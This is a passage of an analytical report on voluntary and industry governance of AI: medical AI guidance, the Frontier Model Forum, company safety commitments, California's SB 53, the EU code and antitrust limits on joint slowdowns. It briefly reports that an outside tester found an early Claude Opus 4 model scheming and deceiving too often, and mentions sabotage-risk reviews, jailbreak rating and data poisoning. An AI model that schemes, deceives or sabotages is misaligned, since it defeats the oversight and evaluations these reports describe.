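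The FDA has since recognised another AAMI report, CR515 of 2025, on security problems specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a system's training data. The law firm Hogan Lovells says that the FDA's security questions about AI devices increased dramatically after that recognition and the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. This is the firm's impression of its clients' cases rather than a count, and it cannot separate the effect of the AAMI report from that of the draft guidance. It does suggest that FDA reviewers were asking for this information before any final AI guidance required them to.

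### Guidance for hospitals that use AI

Many of the AI tools in a hospital are not medical devices, so the FDA may never review software that drafts notes, schedules appointments or handles billing. Even an authorised device can perform badly in a hospital whose patients differ from the patients it was tested on.

Two private bodies, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), have written guidance for this gap. Medicare accepts the Joint Commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the programme's conditions. CHAI is a non-profit whose backers include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. The Joint Commission (2025) announced their partnership that June and said that it would promote good practice in over 80 per cent of US healthcare organisations, a figure that describes potential reach rather than uptake.

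They published the guidance in September 2025. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements.

| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance | Name people responsible for AI and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care |
| Data security | Encrypt patient data and limit what suppliers may do with it |
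| Quality monitoring | Ask suppliers how they tested a tool, and keep checking it after installation |
| Reporting | Report safety events confidentially to an independent organisation |
| Risk and bias | Find out whether the tool suits the hospital's own patients |
| Training | Teach staff how to use each tool and what its limits are |

The guidance's most practical advice is on monitoring. Staff should first ask how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed poorly. A hospital would then check more often on a program that recommends treatment than on one that books rooms. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy or fixed interval between checks, so two hospitals could follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

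The passage on reporting recommends voluntary reports partly because they encourage innovation by "reducing the potential for introducing new regulatory requirements". Trade bodies often want to head off regulation but seldom say so in the technical text itself. The drawback of voluntary reporting is that a hospital can keep an embarrassing failure to itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether few reports mean few failures.

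In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible AI use (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). Certification is voluntary and separate from accreditation. It covers five areas, including governance, data management and monitoring, but does not validate individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). At about the same time, CHAI published detailed playbooks after consulting more than 100 healthcare organisations. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) describes them as a practical framework for hospitals that want the certificate.

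Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced on 29 July that it was the first network to be certified. The Joint Commission had reviewed its governance, privacy safeguards, bias checks, monitoring, staff training and information for patients. The network announced this about six weeks after the launch, so it must have had most of these arrangements already. The certificate may have given patients useful information about a well-prepared organisation, but it probably changed little there. The announcement gives no figures on errors by AI tools before or after certification.

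Hospitals have less reason to follow this guidance than manufacturers do to follow the FDA's, because a hospital without the certificate keeps its accreditation and its Medicare payments. The Joint Commission could change that without waiting for Congress by moving some of the seven elements into its accreditation standards.

### The cartel charge

The strongest opposition came from the federal government. *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts* (Moura, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, accused CHAI of trying to "build a regulatory cartel". Kennedy's deputy at the time, Jim O'Neill, said the coalition did not speak for the department, and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, shared O'Neill's concern, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. O'Neill told Politico that start-ups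 felt they had to join CHAI to compete, and that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors". Gizmodo quotes the department's promise not to let CHAI or any other private group act as a regulator with implied government backing. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, called the arrangement "regulatory outsourcing" to companies that profit from the result.

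CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that its work is voluntary and is meant to inform regulators, not replace them. The coalition has about 3,000 members, so it includes more than large technology companies and hospital systems, but the membership count does not show who has the most influence over the drafts.

The certificate assesses hospitals, not products, which weakens part of the charge, because a certified hospital can buy a start-up's software without CHAI having approved it. But the guidance also tells hospitals to ask suppliers about testing and bias, and suggests CHAI's own model card, a standard summary of an AI tool, for collecting the answers. If enough hospitals included that card in their tenders, a small company would have to complete it whether or not it joined the coalition, as device makers complete MDS2. That would take a start-up some time, though much less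 than submitting its product to a CHAI-approved laboratory. CHAI had certified two such laboratories by October 2025, and O'Neill's complaint applies better to them than to the hospital certificate.

The dispute has left the two kinds of medical AI guidance with different backers. The FDA recognises AAMI's documents and uses them when it reviews devices, while the health department that oversees the FDA has publicly disowned CHAI. Eight months later, the Joint Commission went ahead with its certificate without the department's support.

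## AI developers' own body and their voluntary commitments

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models, have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which dates from July 2023. No equivalent of the FDA exists to recognise its documents. The Forum's members have also made promises directly to governments, and California and the EU have since turned some of those promises into legal duties.

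### Six companies and a small budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Each of the six has a board seat. The job titles listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) show that at least four of the directors work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Even if the six companies had supplied all the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each would have paid only $500,000.

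A separate AI Safety Fund of $12 million, which philanthropists also support, pays for outside research. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant paid for a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and securing them against theft. The Forum's newest project rates jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each one on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to find and use. A shared scale could help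 companies fix the worst problems first if different assessors reach similar scores. The Forum is still testing whether they do, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

In March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Sharing remains voluntary. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. It does not give the number of exchanges or an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one. Three months later the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections to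 encourage sharing.

### No penalty for ignoring the advice

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company can join only if it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publishes its guidelines for assessing their risks, and has a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside evaluations and promise to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. These conditions are stricter than those of the early Responsible Care program, which had no such test of a chemical company's record.

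But the conditions apply to applicants, and the Forum names no penalty for a member that later ignores a technical report. It has only six members, each with a board seat, so any punishment would need the agreement of companies that might later face the same treatment. The Forum would also lose a large part of its income if it expelled a member.

### One report checked against its members

The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes several ways for outsiders to test a developer's safety claims. Outside checks leave a public record, so they are a useful way to see whether members use the methods the paper describes. Members have published examples of most of the methods.

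| Kind of check | What the outsider does | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | Judges whether the developer's tests measure the right thing | OpenAI listed which expert recommendations it had accepted and rejected for its open-weight model, gpt-oss |
| Holistic review | Judges whether the evidence supports the safety conclusion | The non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models |
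| Open-ended assessment | Runs tests of its own design | Apollo Research tested Google's Gemini 3 before release |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards | The UK's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent |
| Extra expertise | Helps the developer to build its tests | Biosecurity specialists helped to design Anthropic's virology tasks |

Some of these checks had visible results. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often, and Anthropic published that advice. There is less on record for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025. The report also describes replication, in which an outsider reruns the developer's own tests, but notes that this is expensive and often difficult. Public examples of replication are harder to find.

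On this evidence Anthropic, Google and OpenAI match the report, but its guidance is loose enough that doing so is easy. The Forum describes the contents as practices that members have "used or considered", not prescribed standards. It leaves the timing and depth of each check to the developer, and its advice applies only "where appropriate". A member that hired one outside tester for one model would be following it. The report therefore gives an auditor even less to check than FIA's advice on trading controls, which at least asked every firm to have an order limit. The companies in the table were also using outside testers before the Forum published the report, so their practice probably shaped the guidance more than the reverse.

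Outsiders also need to know how a developer ran its tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with an independent reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others left out, although these were among the most detailed reports available. *Frontier AI auditing* proposes a stricter system with continuous monitoring, graded levels of assurance and access to non-public information. It argues that frontier AI receives less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance.

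### Promises to governments

On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: the Forum's four founders, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July, bringing the total to 16. The eight commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies also agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and the Frontier Model Forum was partly a way of doing so.

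At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set out the level of severe risk the company considered intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. METR counted 12 published frameworks in 2025, so about 60 per cent of the 20 signatories had published one.

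### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

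These scores measure something between uptake and implementation, because the researchers checked for public evidence but could not inspect the companies. A company might guard its model weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves, so a zero does not prove that it did nothing. A published policy can also earn credit even if staff do not follow it. No one seems to have repeated the scoring in 2026.

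The frameworks promised in Seoul scored lower. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which the company would pause development. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, but the missing pause point is a serious gap because a promise to stop at an intolerable risk means little if the company has not defined that risk.

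*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including EU law and the FDA's regulation of medical AI. Rost judged the developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest design of the six, but said they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. His ratings are one analyst's judgement and do not measure how well any particular company keeps its commitments.

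### Companies rewrite their own rules

A company can stay in compliance with its own safety policy by changing the policy. Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited the decision in a public statement that November.

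OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both companies were right that a pause by one developer does not stop the others. But competition was just as foreseeable when Anthropic made its promise, and a commitment that holds only until a rival moves ahead offers little protection in a race. The chemical companies King and Lenox studied faced no such conflict between following the code and keeping up with competitors, since few customers choose a chemical because it was developed first.

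### Company policies become legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue.

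*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the Act trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets public bodies check their claims. It notes that the Act has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report, one of whose writers has since joined Anthropic, generally supports the approach but expects California to need stronger testing and fuller incident reports.

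SB 53 gave more legal force to the companies' own promises than to the Forum's reports. It requires each developer to explain how its framework uses national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and a company could cite the Forum's reports in that explanation. But the developer must follow its own framework, and it decides most of what the framework contains. A stricter framework therefore gives the developer more ways to break the law. Anthropic's February revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Nothing shows that the law caused the revision, but other developers now have the same reason to promise less.

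The EU uses a common text instead. Its AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from industry and others. It is voluntary, but signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Its expectations for outside testing also go further than the Forum's. The code generally expects independent evaluators to help test models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

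Meta refused to sign the EU AI Act's code of practice. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to *Meta eu ai act code of practice agreement*, a reposted news story. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and joined both the White House and Seoul pledges, but it did not accept this more precise text backed by a regulator. It must still comply with the Act, and the regulator can ask it to show compliance in another way.

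The laws also apply to different models. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 computing operations during training, while California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. According to *Beyond Training*, developers can also add capability after training by letting a model compute for longer on each question, and none of the thresholds it examined counts that computation.

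### Did voluntary work hold back the law?

Companies have offered voluntary measures as an alternative to state laws. In its March 2025 proposals for the President's AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that developers get relief from state AI bills in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month without accepting that exemption. Two technology trade associations, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it.

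The Forum itself was less vocal in the debate over SB 53. Its list of publications includes five responses to US government consultations and testimony to a House subcommittee, but no submission on the bill. Member companies and broader trade associations argued over it instead, and the Forum's members disagreed with one another.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for some serious harms. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly, he said, because it targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence that voluntary commitments pre-empted legislation. SB 53, which replaced the bill, relied much more on documents that companies had already agreed to write. The commitments may therefore have affected the form of the law more than its timing, as FIA's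 advice did for futures trading.

The clearest sign of government deference came in 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a US-led standards body that would check models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. According to Li (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn of a story in The Information, that plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

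Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new authority would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers are still undecided. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to competitors.

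None of this has kept Congress from drafting laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals on the table on 4 December 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and would rely on independent organisations to verify companies' claims.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and would also use independent verifiers.
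- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet official safety standards and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. None has passed. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If either of the first two bills passed, the industry's planned certification of auditors could become valuable, because the companies would already have a say in who counted as a qualified verifier.

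### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Suppose two developers each expect to earn 100 from a new model. If one delays alone for safety tests, it loses customers and earns 40. If both delay, each earns 80. A developer that values the extra safety at 30 would accept a joint delay, which costs it 20, but not a delay on its own, which costs it 60. Anthropic described roughly this problem when it gave up its unilateral pause.

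But a joint delay is an agreement between competitors to hold back a product, and customers would get the better model later. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly suspicious of limits on output. Sharing a list of jailbreaks is much safer legally because it does not limit what each company may sell. The Forum says its information-sharing system is built to comply with antitrust law.

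In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Similar speeches are probably weaker evidence still. Even a weak suit may make company lawyers more cautious about what executives discuss.

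Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation is another option. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, so developers that complied would be following a government order rather than making a deal with each other.

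### Is there a gatekeeper?

Cloud providers look like the closest equivalent to browser makers, because most developers need their data centres. *Beyond Training* discusses proposals for them to check customers' identities, keep records and refuse service to developers that break the rules. These are still proposals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud services, sit on the Forum's board and have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, so they would be policing themselves or companies they partly own. They also have little control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on other machines.

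Insurers could charge less to developers that follow good practice, but recent evidence suggests they are withdrawing from AI coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes all generative AI gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one. Insurers also have few past claims to use in pricing the catastrophic harms that the Forum studies.

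Large customers can demand evidence before they buy, and the AI guidance for banks and hospitals encourages them to. But a bank mainly wants to know whether a model will leak its data or give its customers wrong answers, and it has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a weapon. No large customer appears to have dropped a developer for breaking its White House or Seoul commitments.

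Governments are also customers and can write conditions into their contracts. A July 2025 presidential order told US agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. These conditions were unrelated to the Forum's guidance or the companies' safety frameworks.

The US government has much more influence over releases than the Forum does. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, whereas the Forum's report on outside assessments left each company to decide whether to do so.
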